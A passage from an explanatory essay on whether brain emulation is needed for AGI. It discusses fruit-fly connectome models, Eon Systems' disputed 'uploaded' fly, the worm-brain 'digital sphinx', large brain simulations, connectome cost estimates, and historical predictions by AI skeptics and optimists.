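Some of the 58 were hard to guess. Biologists thought that a group of taste neurons known as Ir94e helped attract flies to weak salt. The model correctly predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, but that even strongly activating them would not stop a fly from responding to very sweet food, whereas activating bitter-sensing neurons would. It also correctly predicted that one group of touch neurons on the antennae would strongly activate a particular grooming neuron and another group wouldn't, though both connect to it directly.

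The team also tested whether the model's behavior depended on its wiring. With the real connection strengths, the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every simulation. When the researchers shuffled the strengths at random among the connections, the neurons activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations.

However, the model's results depended on more than the wiring. The researchers assumed that the transmitter glutamate inhibits neurons, though in flies it can also excite them. When they made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false alarm rate in the test of 106 types rose from 1% to 16%.

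These results look far better than the poor match Randi's team found for the worm, but the two teams ran very different tests. Shiu's team mostly asked yes-or-no questions about short routes between a sense organ and a few known neurons, and they warn that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Randi's team asked how strongly each neuron affects every other, and nobody has yet tested the fly model that way.

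Shiu and colleagues also expect their model to do badly wherever neuropeptides matter, as they do in the worm. The model did not predict that a neuron type named Usnea is important for feeding. When the team blocked neuropeptide processing in Usnea neurons, flies fed as poorly as they do when researchers silence those neurons.

### Eon's virtual fly

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats, while a cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickers beside it. Wissner-Gross called it "a copy of a biological brain", according to *Researchers upload model of fly's brain to Matrix, let it control virtual body* (Tangermann, 2026). Michael Andregg, who runs Eon, wrote that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*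 (Mindplex, 2026) quotes him as calling it "a real uploaded animal".

The company explained a few days later how the fly worked, in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Shiu, who now works there, was one of the five people who built it. They had joined together existing models:

| Part | Where it came from | What it does in the video |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | Shiu and colleagues | Turns tastes and touches into a few signals for the body |
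| Vision | A 2024 model by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues | Has little effect on what the fly does |
| Body | NeuroMechFly v2, a virtual fly with 87 joints | Moves and collides like a physical object |
| Walking | Slightly modified NeuroMechFly controllers | Coordinates the legs |

The program alternates between simulating the brain and the body, 15 ms at a time. When virtual dust lands on the fly, the program activates touch neurons on the antennae, and the signal spreads through the brain model to neurons that start grooming. Eon's software reads the activity of those neurons and triggers the body's grooming controls. After the body moves, the program updates what the fly senses and runs the brain model again.

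A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord. Eon used only a few of them. One sets the speed, two steer and others start grooming. Another neuron, MN9, starts feeding. In a living fly, roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord help turn signals from the brain into leg movements, but Eon's simulated fly has no nerve cord.

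Eon compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. That is a fair way to study steering. But the fly's leg movements, which may impress viewers, correspond to the engine, and the connectome played no part in producing them.

Accounts differ on whether Eon used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns from the rewards. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used it to connect the parts. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* contrasts Eon's work with projects that relied on this method, and Wissner-Gross denied that the fly was a reinforcement learning program.

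Eon's own description is more precise than any of these. It attributes the walking controllers to imitation learning, which means training on the movements of real flies. Imitation learning sometimes uses reinforcement learning, by rewarding a program for matching recorded movements, so the description doesn't completely rule out reinforcement learning. Either way, the simulated fly learned to walk from recordings of real flies, without using its wiring map. Eon's engineers also chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron affects the body, and the company admits that such choices can be made "somewhat arbitrarily".

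### The objections to Eon's claim

Although the Carboncopies Foundation is a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, it published a critique titled *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. Its main objection is that a body with built-in controllers for walking and grooming can hide the errors of the brain that directs it. If the brain sends a noisy or badly timed signal, the controllers still produce a tidy step. The environment was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action available at any moment.

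A short script could probably produce a similar video by making the virtual fly groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk towards the food. According to EPFL, the Swiss university that developed NeuroMechFly, the virtual body could already follow smells and avoid obstacles without a connectome.

Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia, told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if someone connected it to NeuroMechFly in this way. He added that outsiders couldn't tell whether Eon's model was better than a random network, because Eon hadn't published the details.

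The Carboncopies Foundation wants researchers to compare activity inside the model with activity inside a fly. For example, a fly's brain contains a ring of neurons that works as a compass. As the fly turns, a patch of activity moves round the ring to track its heading. An emulation should have a working compass too, even when nothing in its behaviour reveals one. An upload of a particular fly should also carry that fly's memories, but Eon's model doesn't learn or remember anything.

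Eon has given up part of its claim. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say this was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He said the company had wanted to show people something exciting that was no longer science fiction. Andregg has defended the word "upload" by arguing that there are different levels of uploading. But if a simplified model with some real wiring counts as a partial upload, Shiu's 2024 model already was one, and Eon added only a body.

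Critics of Eon's simulated fly sometimes overstate their case. The fly starts to groom because a signal travels from touch neurons to grooming neurons through wiring copied from a real fly, and Shiu's team had compared that route with experiments on real flies. Eon could show how much of the behavior in its video depends on the wiring by shuffling the connection strengths, as Shiu's team did, and running the simulation again. If the fly still ate and groomed at the right moments, those behaviors would not depend on the real connectome. Eon's description does not include such a test.

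### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton and John Tuthill at the University of Washington posted a preprint about their "digital sphinx". They connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body. An artificial neural network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The team trained this network with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the legs moved like those of real flies, and left the worm simulation unchanged.

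The fly walked convincingly, although worms have no legs and their nervous system can't contain instructions for walking on six legs. Brunton and Tuthill conclude that realistic behaviour is no evidence of a realistic brain when a trained network sits between the brain and the body. They suspect that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's, because all the learning takes place in the trained network.

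A network can do this because it only needs to produce activity varied enough for the translator to work with, and doesn't have to contain a walking pattern itself. If one neuron's activity rises while another's falls, the translator can learn to lift a leg on the first signal and lower it on the second.

The journal eLife published the preprint in August 2026 with comments from three reviewers, who liked the message but had reservations about the experiment. The team hadn't tested whether the fly still walked when the worm's wiring was replaced with random or shuffled wiring, so their suspicion remains untested. Two reviewers pointed out that worm crawling and fly walking are both rhythmic. The translator may have adapted a real rhythm in the worm's network to the fly's legs, which would make the result less absurd than it looks. A worm's brain might do much worse at steering by sight.

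One reviewer asked how the researchers would have discovered that their model was meaningless if they hadn't known it from the start. If they had used a fly's brain by mistake and it had walked equally well, no test in the preprint would have distinguished the two.

The sphinx also differs from Eon's fly in how its brain and body are linked. Eon says that it set those links by hand, while Brunton and Tuthill trained theirs. The experiment shows that a realistic walk does not imply a realistic brain. As the first reviewer noted, this also applies to more carefully documented models that use reinforcement learning to fill in unknown numbers.

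### The male fly's connectome

Eon's fly had no nerve cord partly because the map it was based on covered only the brain. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a map that Google and Janelia released on 3 September 2026 after ten years of work. It covers a male fly's brain and ventral nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synapses, and is the largest finished connectome by number of neurons. A complete map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord had come out shortly before.

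With both, researchers can follow a signal from the eye or antenna to the neurons that move the legs, so modellers no longer have to pass the brain's output to a ready-made controller. They can also compare the two sexes and see how much the wiring varies between individuals. The new map still doesn't include synapse strengths or neuron properties, for the same reasons as in the worm.

Within two weeks, people had posted videos in which the male fly's connectome appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, run the shooter Doom, control a robot and trade cryptocurrency. The neuroscientist Mineault looked for the code behind these videos. Most of the projects whose code he could find did not run a complete loop from the senses through the fly's wiring to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said it had learned one song and couldn't play others, so it wasn't really responding to what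 it saw.

Other creators trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as Brunton and Tuthill had done deliberately. Some used backpropagation to adjust the connectome's own connection strengths until it could do the task. This keeps the fly's pattern of connections but not the strengths that evolution and the fly's life gave them. Mineault enjoyed the videos and thinks some real science may come out of them, but he considers a full loop through an unaltered connectome an unsolved research problem.

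### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly. The best-known attempt to simulate a mammal's brain, the Blue Brain Project, began in 2005, long before anyone had mapped a fly's brain. The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded it at EPFL to build detailed simulations of rodent brain tissue on an IBM supercomputer. In 2009 he told an audience in Oxford that it was not impossible to build a human brain and that "we can do it in 10 years".

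The European Commission made Markram's next plan, the Human Brain Project, one of its flagship research programmes in 2013. It was supposed to receive about €1 billion over ten years, and its long-term goal was to simulate the human brain.

In July 2014 neuroscientists published an open letter to the Commission, and more than 700 eventually signed it. They thought the project's approach was too narrow and likely to fail, and they objected to a recent decision to remove research on cognition from its core. They asked for an independent review of its science and management, and threatened to boycott the project. In 2015 a mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism. Markram lost his leading role, and the project turned towards building tools and databases for other researchers.

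The Human Brain Project cost about €600 million and ended in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online platform for brain data, computers whose chips imitate nerve cells, and personalised models that may help surgeons plan operations for epilepsy.

Blue Brain's best-known result, from 2015, was a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with 31,000 neurons and about 37 million synapses. Nobody had a connectome of that tissue, so Markram's team reconstructed some neurons in detail, filled the volume with copies and variations of them, and connected them using rules about where their branches came close together. The simulated tissue reproduced several patterns of activity seen in experiments. One of the eLife reviewers of the digital sphinx nonetheless calls Blue Brain a failed project whose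 history should warn against assuming that more biological detail will bring more insight.

Markram's ten-year deadline passed in 2019, and his forecast failed as clearly as Dalrymple's did for the worm. Lack of money is a weaker excuse here than it was for OpenWorm, though only part of the €600 million went into simulation. No budget in 2013 could have bought a wiring map of a mammal's brain, because the mapping methods were far too slow. The signatories of the open letter deserve credit for saying early and publicly that the plan would not work.

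### More neurons and less data

Since then modellers have simulated much larger pieces of brain. The Allen Institute describes a 230,000-neuron model of a column of the mouse's visual cortex. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives 50,000 for such a column, probably counting only the detailed neurons in the model's core and not the much simpler ones around them.

In November 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute and Japan presented a simulation of the mouse's whole cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. It had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and each neuron consisted of many compartments with their own voltages. The simulation didn't learn, and it took up to 32 seconds to calculate one second of activity. The team built the wiring from databases of cell types and the connections between regions, so the numbers and kinds of connections are realistic, but no particular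 synapse corresponds to one in a real mouse.

The largest simulation of a human brain, run at Fudan University in Shanghai in 2024, modeled 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. Asimov Press reports that it ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so simulating about five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. Each neuron had about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth as many as in a real brain. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains, and such a scan can't show individual cells.

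The Fudan team tuned their model until it closely matched signals from brain scans. But each point in such a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, so a model can match the scans even if almost every neuron in it behaves wrongly.

| Simulation | Neurons | Where the wiring came from |
|---|---|---|
| Fly brain, 2024 | 127,400 | A map of nearly every synapse in one fly |
| Rat cortex (Blue Brain), 2015 | 31,000 | Rules about which branches lie close together |
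| Mouse cortex (Fugaku), 2025 | About 9 million | Statistics on cell types and regions |
| Human brain (Fudan), 2024 | 86 billion | An MRI scan of one person |

The fly is the only animal in the table whose wiring the modellers knew. None of the larger simulations is a copy of any animal's brain, however close its neuron count comes to a human's. They are useful for finding out what hardware can handle and for studying how activity spreads through large networks.

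Little of the data needed to copy a mouse's brain exists. In 2025 a consortium that included the Allen Institute published the wiring of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 500 million synapses. A mouse's brain is roughly 500 cubic millimetres, so this is about 0.2% of it. Google and its partners are working to map a piece about ten times as large.

### The 2008 roadmap

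Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in their 2008 roadmap how much computing power it would take to emulate a human brain in real time. The answer depended on the level of detail. They then extrapolated the falling price of computers to find the earliest year in which a machine costing $1 million would be powerful enough:

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that add up inputs and fire | 10^18 | 2019 |
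| Electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 |
| The same, with the cell's chemistry | 10^25 | 2044 |

The first date was much too early. In 2022, Frontier in Tennessee became the first supercomputer to manage 10^18 operations a second on the standard test, and it cost about $600 million. The roadmap gave 2019 only as the earliest possible year, so Frontier doesn't strictly refute it, but the date would have badly misled anyone who used it for planning. Zanichelli and colleagues add that memory and the speed of data transfer between chips now limit mammal-sized simulations more than raw processing power does.

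The measurements have improved more than the computers have disappointed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the position in 2008 with that in 2025, and the male fly's connectome has since raised the first figure:

| | 2008 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the largest complete connectome | 302 (worm) | More than 166,000 (fly) |
| Neurons that electrodes can record at once | A few hundred | Several thousand |
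| Neurons that calcium imaging can record at once | A few thousand | About 1 million, in mice |
| Neurons that voltage imaging can record at once | Hundreds | Tens of thousands |

A million neurons is still less than 2% of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of whole brains to become affordable while recordings still cover only a small part of the cells. Researchers would then have to infer what most neurons do from their structure and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably. The zebrafish larva may be the best animal for learning how to do this, because its brain is transparent and a microscope can film nearly all of its neurons. Januszewski and Jain report that Google has released a preliminary dataset with both the activity and the wiring of the same larva, a combination that worm researchers have wanted for years.

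Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of this century if modelling the electrical behaviour of neurons captured enough detail, and that emulations of simple mammals would come one or two decades earlier. Current estimates for humans are similar, with the Allen Institute putting a human emulation a few decades away. It forecasts emulations of both the fruit fly and the zebrafish in three to eight years, between 2029 and 2034. People will be able to check that forecast if they first agree on what counts as an emulation.

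### What a mouse connectome would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published an estimate for mapping all the connections in a mouse's brain. Asimov Press summarises it and sets a much cheaper one beside it:

| | Wellcome, 2023 | Asimov Press |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $7.2 to $21.3 billion | About $100 million |
| Time | Up to 17 years | About 5 years |
| Cost per neuron | Roughly $100 to $300 | About $1.40 |

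Almost all of Wellcome's cost estimate is for proofreading, in which people would correct the mistakes software makes when tracing neurons. Wellcome put this at $7 to $21 billion. It put the imaging at $200 to $300 million, using 20 electron microscopes that would run continuously for about five years and produce 500 petabytes of data.

The cheaper estimate depends on three recent methods working together on a whole brain. The first is expansion microscopy. Researchers infuse the tissue with a gel that swells to twenty times its original size, so that a light microscope can show details that used to require an electron microscope. The second is a set of protein "barcodes" from the nonprofit E11 Bio, which give each neuron its own combination of colours. If tracing software loses track of a thin branch, it can match the colours on either side of the gap. The third is PATHFINDER, a Google program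 that traces neurons and can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, according to Asimov Press.

At that speed, proofreading a mouse's brain, which has a volume of about 500 billion cubic micrometres, would take around 7.4 million hours. If these are hours of computing, a thousand copies of the program could finish in about ten months. If a person has to work alongside the program, wages of $30 an hour would add up to more than $220 million, twice the whole budget. The estimate of $100 million therefore depends on the barcodes and better software removing most of the remaining human work.

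The cost per neuron would also have to fall about seventyfold from the roughly $100 spent in recent work on zebrafish larvae. It fell by more than that between the worm and the zebrafish, but that took almost forty years. The five-year estimate starts when someone funds the work, so it is not a forecast of when a map will exist.

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's and about 2,500 times the volume. Even at Asimov Press's price for a mouse connectome, a human one would cost about $120 billion if the cost grows with the number of neurons, or about $250 billion if it grows with volume.

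## Does AGI depend on being able to simulate a brain?

The failure to emulate the worm is relevant to AGI only if building AGI requires copying a brain, and people who cite it rarely defend that assumption.

A skeptic can defend the claim that AGI depends on simulating a brain by arguing that human brains are the only things everyone agrees have general intelligence, and so the only working example to study. If scientists understood how nervous systems produce flexible behaviour, they should be able to explain one with 302 neurons. They can't, so they probably lack the basic principles needed to design an intelligent machine from scratch. The remaining option is to copy the brain, which will take a very long time because real neurons are far more complicated than artificial ones.

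Kassan quantified the last point. Each connection in an artificial neural network is described by one number, but he thought describing a real synapse would take at least 10,000. He concluded that the human cortex was at least 600 billion times more complicated than any artificial network of 2006.

The difficulty of simulating a worm's brain is weak evidence that scientists are missing basic principles. Worm modellers lack measurements, such as the strengths of the synapses. Even an engineer who understands radios perfectly can't copy a particular radio from a photograph of its wires. The difficulty is therefore at least as much evidence of missing data as of missing theory.

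### How complicated is a single neuron?

*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) reprints the best-known attempt to compare real and artificial neurons, which Beniaguev published in 2021 with Idan Segev and Michael London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. They simulated a large neuron from a rat's cortex in detail on a computer, sent random signals to the synapses all over its branches, and recorded its output for more than 200 hours of simulated time. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict whether the neuron would fire in each millisecond.

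They repeated this with simpler neurons:

| Simulated neuron | Artificial network that matched it |
|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire, the type in the fly brain model | 1 hidden unit |
| Rat neuron without NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer of 128 units |
| Complete rat neuron | 5 to 8 layers |

The first network to match the complete neuron had seven layers with 128 units each and used the last 153 milliseconds of input. Most of the difference came from NMDA receptors, which let in current only when a signal arrives while the voltage around them is already raised. Neighbouring synapses can therefore strengthen each other's effects, so the neuron's response depends on which inputs arrive together and where.

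To count as a match, a network had to give a moment with a spike a higher spike probability than a moment without one in about 99.1% of such pairs. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, found this kind of score too lenient, because a neuron is silent most of the time and the silent moments dominate the result. When they modelled a different type of neuron, from the hippocampus, a two-layer network explained 96% of the variation in its voltage but missed small, brief jumps that strongly affect when the neuron fires.

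Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) reported that most of the matching networks had about 1,000 artificial neurons. London warned in the article that this doesn't make a real neuron 1,000 times as complex as an artificial one. He and his co-authors also call their result an upper limit, since a smaller network they didn't find might do as well.

In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) matched the same simulated neuron equally well with about 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 10 million for the earlier type of network. Their design has a few internal memories that fade at different speeds, as the voltage in a real neuron does. Much of the depth in the 2021 result therefore came from using a type of network that was badly suited to modelling a neuron.

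The true complexity could also be higher. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out to Quanta Magazine that the study compares one model with another, since nobody can record everything that enters and leaves a real neuron. Human neurons may also be more complex than rat neurons. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a modelled human neuron can produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes (local surges of voltage) in its branches at once, compared with about 14 for a rat's.

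The study is good evidence that a simple artificial unit is a poor copy of a cortical neuron. But it measures how hard a neuron is to imitate, not how much its complexity contributes to intelligence. A pocket calculator isn't intelligent, yet a neural network also needs many units to imitate one exactly.

### The flight analogy

The usual reply to the skeptic is that engineers built aeroplanes without copying birds. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* gives the fullest version of this argument. In the late 1800s, a doubter could have listed many things birds did that nobody understood, such as soaring for miles without a wingbeat. Aeroplanes still flew, although they used far more energy than birds and couldn't flap.

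Kokotajlo thinks the number of mysteries in the brain is almost no evidence about how hard AI is, because evolution would have made brains complicated either way. Suppose a very simple network ten times the size of a human brain would be just as intelligent. Evolution couldn't easily have used it, since a brain that size would need much more food and would hardly fit through the birth canal. It would instead have produced a smaller brain that achieved the same abilities with many special tricks, which neuroscientists would now find baffling.

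Kokotajlo also suggests that better engines made powered flight possible. An assistant collected figures on old engines, which showed that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. In his view, the Wright brothers' experiments determined who flew first but not the decade in which it happened. He calls the analogy weak evidence because it is a single case, and he would like someone to check the history of other attempts to reproduce abilities found in nature.

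*Brains planes blimps and algorithms* objects that the Wright brothers did learn from birds. They studied birds for years, developed simple models of lift, and tested the models in a wind tunnel. They ignored feathers because they knew which part of a bird's wing mattered.

The best objection to the flight analogy is that it assumes the principles of intelligence are already known. George Cayley, an English engineer, had separated the problem of lifting an aircraft from the problem of driving it forward by 1799, more than a century before the Wrights flew. Anyone could also see whether a machine was in the air. AI researchers want a universal theory of intelligence but have "a muddle of details", according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The human brain may not be such a great model* (2020).

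Kokotajlo replies that power can make up for missing knowledge. With engines a hundred times stronger for their weight, people could have flown in very crude machines. But they would still have needed a workable design, and he admits that a stronger engine wouldn't have made Leonardo da Vinci's work. The analogy shows that engineers can leave out most of the biology, though they may not yet know which part to keep.

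Kassan wrote that there were jets and airlines within fifty years of the Wrights' first flight, while fifty years of AI had produced "nothing but promises and failures". But he counted from the first success in flight and from the first attempt in AI. If he had counted from Cayley's aircraft design instead, flight would also have gone fifty years without a powered flight.

### Building something nobody understands

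An aircraft designer has to know why a wing works, but people can build a neural network without that kind of knowledge, just as evolution produced intelligence without understanding it. The network's makers choose a task, a way to score the answers and a method for adjusting the weights, and training finds weights that score well. *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (Nautilus, 2021) notes that software can learn in this way to do things that its programmers don't know how to do.

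The skeptic's argument assumed that an engineer who didn't understand the principles of intelligence could only copy the brain. Training is a third option, and it has already produced programs that do a good deal of intellectual work. However, training requires a score that rewards the right thing. A program can practise chess endlessly because the rules determine who won, but a decision whose results appear in ten years is harder to score.

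The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, thinks engineers can borrow from the brain and still ignore most of it. He begins with a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson had a computer evolve a circuit of 37 logic gates on a chip. The circuit worked, but it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips, and its parts seemed to affect each other through stray electrical effects. Byrnes expects brains to be full of similar quirks, because evolution keeps whatever works.

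Byrnes's main example is the circuit of about thirty neurons that drives the stomach rhythm of lobsters and crabs. Biologists have studied it for decades and still can't fully explain how it works, but Byrnes says he could produce a rhythm with one line of code. He argues that whenever a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and write a program that does the same, however messy the neurons are.

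He concludes from this that the main principles of human intelligence will be easier to understand than the nervous system of a tiny worm. By human intelligence he means a list of known abilities, such as holding a conversation or inventing things. By the worm's nervous system he means everything in it that helps the worm reproduce, including a reaction that may matter once in several generations. He accepts that understanding a particular worm behaviour is manageable.

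Byrnes makes a good case that failing to emulate the worm doesn't prevent anyone from building AGI, but a weaker case that AGI is close. Although the purpose of the lobster's stomach circuit is easy to see, he says the cortex learns to predict and act using some techniques people understand and "others we don't". The principles that skeptics say are missing could be among those others. Byrnes calls his belief that AGI is perhaps a few decades away a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling", and says that many people who know more than he does disagree.

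### Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed

Some forecasters skipped the question of how intelligence works and asked when computers would be as fast as a brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known answer in 1997. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because he knew how much computing a robot needed to do a similar job:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second.
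2. A robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it needs about 10^14.

Moravec expected cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s, based on the falling price of computing. His forecast was about hardware, and it came true, although Kassan had cited the date as an example of roboticists' science fiction. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card that does about 10^14 arithmetic operations a second for about $2,000, or roughly $1,000 in 1997 money. The match is loose, because Moravec counted general instructions and the card needs a computer around it.

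His estimate of the brain's computing power is much less certain. He assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per gram as the retina and that a robot's program does everything useful that a retina does. In 2005, Ray Kurzweil instead scaled up from several parts of the brain, and in 2020 Joseph Carlsmith compared a range of approaches for Open Philanthropy.

The single-neuron studies give two more estimates. A network does about two operations per adjustable number for every millisecond it simulates. A network with ten million adjustable numbers therefore needs 2 × 10^10 operations a second to simulate one neuron, and simulating 86 billion neurons this way would take about 1.7 × 10^21. With the smallest model from Spieler and colleagues, the total falls to about 1.4 × 10^18. Both estimates are probably too high, since most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum that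 are much simpler than the rat neuron in these studies.

| Estimate | What the computer would do | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1997 | Match the brain's abilities | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Match the brain's abilities | 10^16 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Match the brain's abilities | 10^15 is probably enough |
| From Spieler and colleagues | Imitate every neuron | About 10^18 |
| From Beniaguev | Imitate every neuron | About 10^21 |
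| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Copy every neuron's workings | 10^18 to 10^25 |

The highest figure is 10^11 times the lowest. If the computing speed available at a given price doubled every two years, going from the lowest figure to the highest would take 73 years. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, took the neuron study as a sign that people underestimate the computing power of animal brains. That is reasonable for anyone who wants to imitate neurons, but the low estimates are of the computing needed to do what the brain does by any method.

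Computing speed alone doesn't prove the optimists right, because a fast computer still needs a program. Kassan wrote that even with unlimited computing power, "we wouldn't know what to do with it." The worm is evidence for his view, since an ordinary computer can easily run equations for its 302 neurons, and faster computers haven't provided the missing numbers.

A person also spends years learning, so Kokotajlo uses the tougher milestone of training a brain-sized network for a human lifetime. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second, this takes 10^14 × 10^9 = 10^23 operations. OpenAI used about three times as many operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, but GPT-3 was not AGI.

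Skeptics can't win the argument with this milestone either. If the brain does 10^22 operations a second, the milestone is 10^31 operations, far more than any training run has used so far. If the milestone was instead 10^23, an optimist can answer that the details take a few more years to work out. An imaginary optimist in Kokotajlo's essay expects this, though Kokotajlo says it remains to be seen whether this character is right about AI. He also doesn't specify exactly how to calculate the milestone, which makes it hard to refute.

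### The premise the worm argument needs

The record of attempts to simulate the worm counts directly against forecasts that copying a brain will lead to AGI. Anyone who makes such a forecast has to explain how researchers will measure billions of neurons when they haven't finished measuring the worm's 302.

The difficulty of simulating a brain counts against other routes to AGI only if AGI needs something that engineers can get only by copying a nervous system in detail. Showing that brains have something machines lack isn't enough to establish that. *Why brains beat AI* suggests that the brain has thousands of ways of processing information that AI doesn't. *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, a post on the blog of the software company Galois, also lists neglected features of the brain, but concedes that AGI might come from networks that look very little like one.

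Kokotajlo says a skeptic has to name a feature of the brain, show that AI needs it, and show that engineers won't soon find another way to produce it. He thinks the best candidate is learning from little data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion words and parts of words, roughly 10,000 times as much. A machine that has to run a company or design a new kind of chip may never get that many examples. Researchers have worked on the problem for decades, and larger networks may not improve fast enough to solve it.

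Kokotajlo finds this a good argument but isn't convinced by it. He suspects that in 1895 someone could have argued just as plausibly that aircraft needed a bird's efficiency. The gap in learning is real and may delay AGI. If it does, that will be because nobody has found a better way to learn, and the worm is no evidence that people can find one only by studying the inside of a neuron.

So far, engineers who borrowed ideas from the brain haven't needed to copy it faithfully. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games, which replayed its past experience somewhat as the brain does and learned from rewards in a way that resembles dopamine signaling. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who thinks AI still has a lot to learn from biology, said on a 2024 podcast from The Transmitter that the brain's flexibility probably comes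 from the way it develops. If he is right, engineers might be able to apply that principle without simulating the brain's cells.

The single-neuron work provides a small test of the premise. Segev wanted AI researchers to replace their simple units with ones as complex as a real neuron, and Zador told Quanta Magazine that it was an open question whether this would help. Spieler and colleagues tested their neuron-inspired unit on Pathfinder-X, in which a program sees a picture one point at a time and must decide whether a line connects two dots. The task is related to the connectedness problem, which the perceptron could not solve. Guessing gets half the answers right, and many transformers do no better. The new unit got more than 70% right, so borrowing from biology seems to have helped. But S4, a network based on the mathematics of control systems, had already scored 88% in 2021.

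## How have the skeptics' own claims held up?

Skeptics' predictions about AI deserve the same scrutiny as Simon's and Minsky's. Their claims that machines wouldn't do something by a certain date have mostly held up. Their claims that machines wouldn't do something with a certain method have held up when the skeptic described the method narrowly. Skeptics did worst when they said that computers couldn't do some specific thing at all, such as translate. The claim that AGI will never arrive hasn't been refuted, but only building AGI could refute it.

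### Taube and Shannon

In 1961, the librarian Mortimer Taube published one of the earliest critiques of AI. Muehlhauser found the book's first four chapters so unpersuasive that he stopped reading.

Taube argued that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out intelligent machines. The theorem shows that if a formal system, which derives statements from axioms by fixed rules, is consistent and can express basic arithmetic, there is a true statement it can't prove. Muehlhauser answers that human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so machines might be too. Armstrong and colleagues found that a similar argument by the philosopher John Lucas rests on a hidden assumption that a real program is a perfect logician who instantly knows everything that follows from its axioms. Neither programs nor people reason this way. Lucas's argument is also hard to test because it puts no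 limit on what a machine can do.

Taube's argument about translation is easier to check. He said that computers can't have intuition, and that translating requires it because the words of two languages don't match one to one. He was right that they don't, but Armstrong and colleagues noted that by 2014 computers could translate most passages at least well enough to be understood. Taube also seemed to argue that machines can't learn, though he admitted that some programs had learned to play checkers.

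Shannon's doubts have held up far better. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might require a new type of computer, in which no single component has a simple job and groups of components perform each function together. That describes a trained neural network well, since one weight seldom means anything by itself. Shannon was thinking of new hardware, though, and today's networks run as programs on digital chips. He also expected such a machine to be very hard for people to invent, and in the end they invented a training method that found the weights for them.

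He was too hopeful about heuristic programming, from which he expected "remarkable advances" within ten or twenty years. He said machines that outsmart people were a long way off, if they ever came. He gave no date, so nobody can score that forecast strictly, but it was closer to the truth than Simon's or Minsky's.

John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, spoke on the same 1961 panel and began by saying he was no expert on computers. When Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person, Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" By the time he died in 2002, computers routinely read print and one had beaten the world chess champion, but no machine had come close to AGI.

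### Dreyfus against the rule-writers

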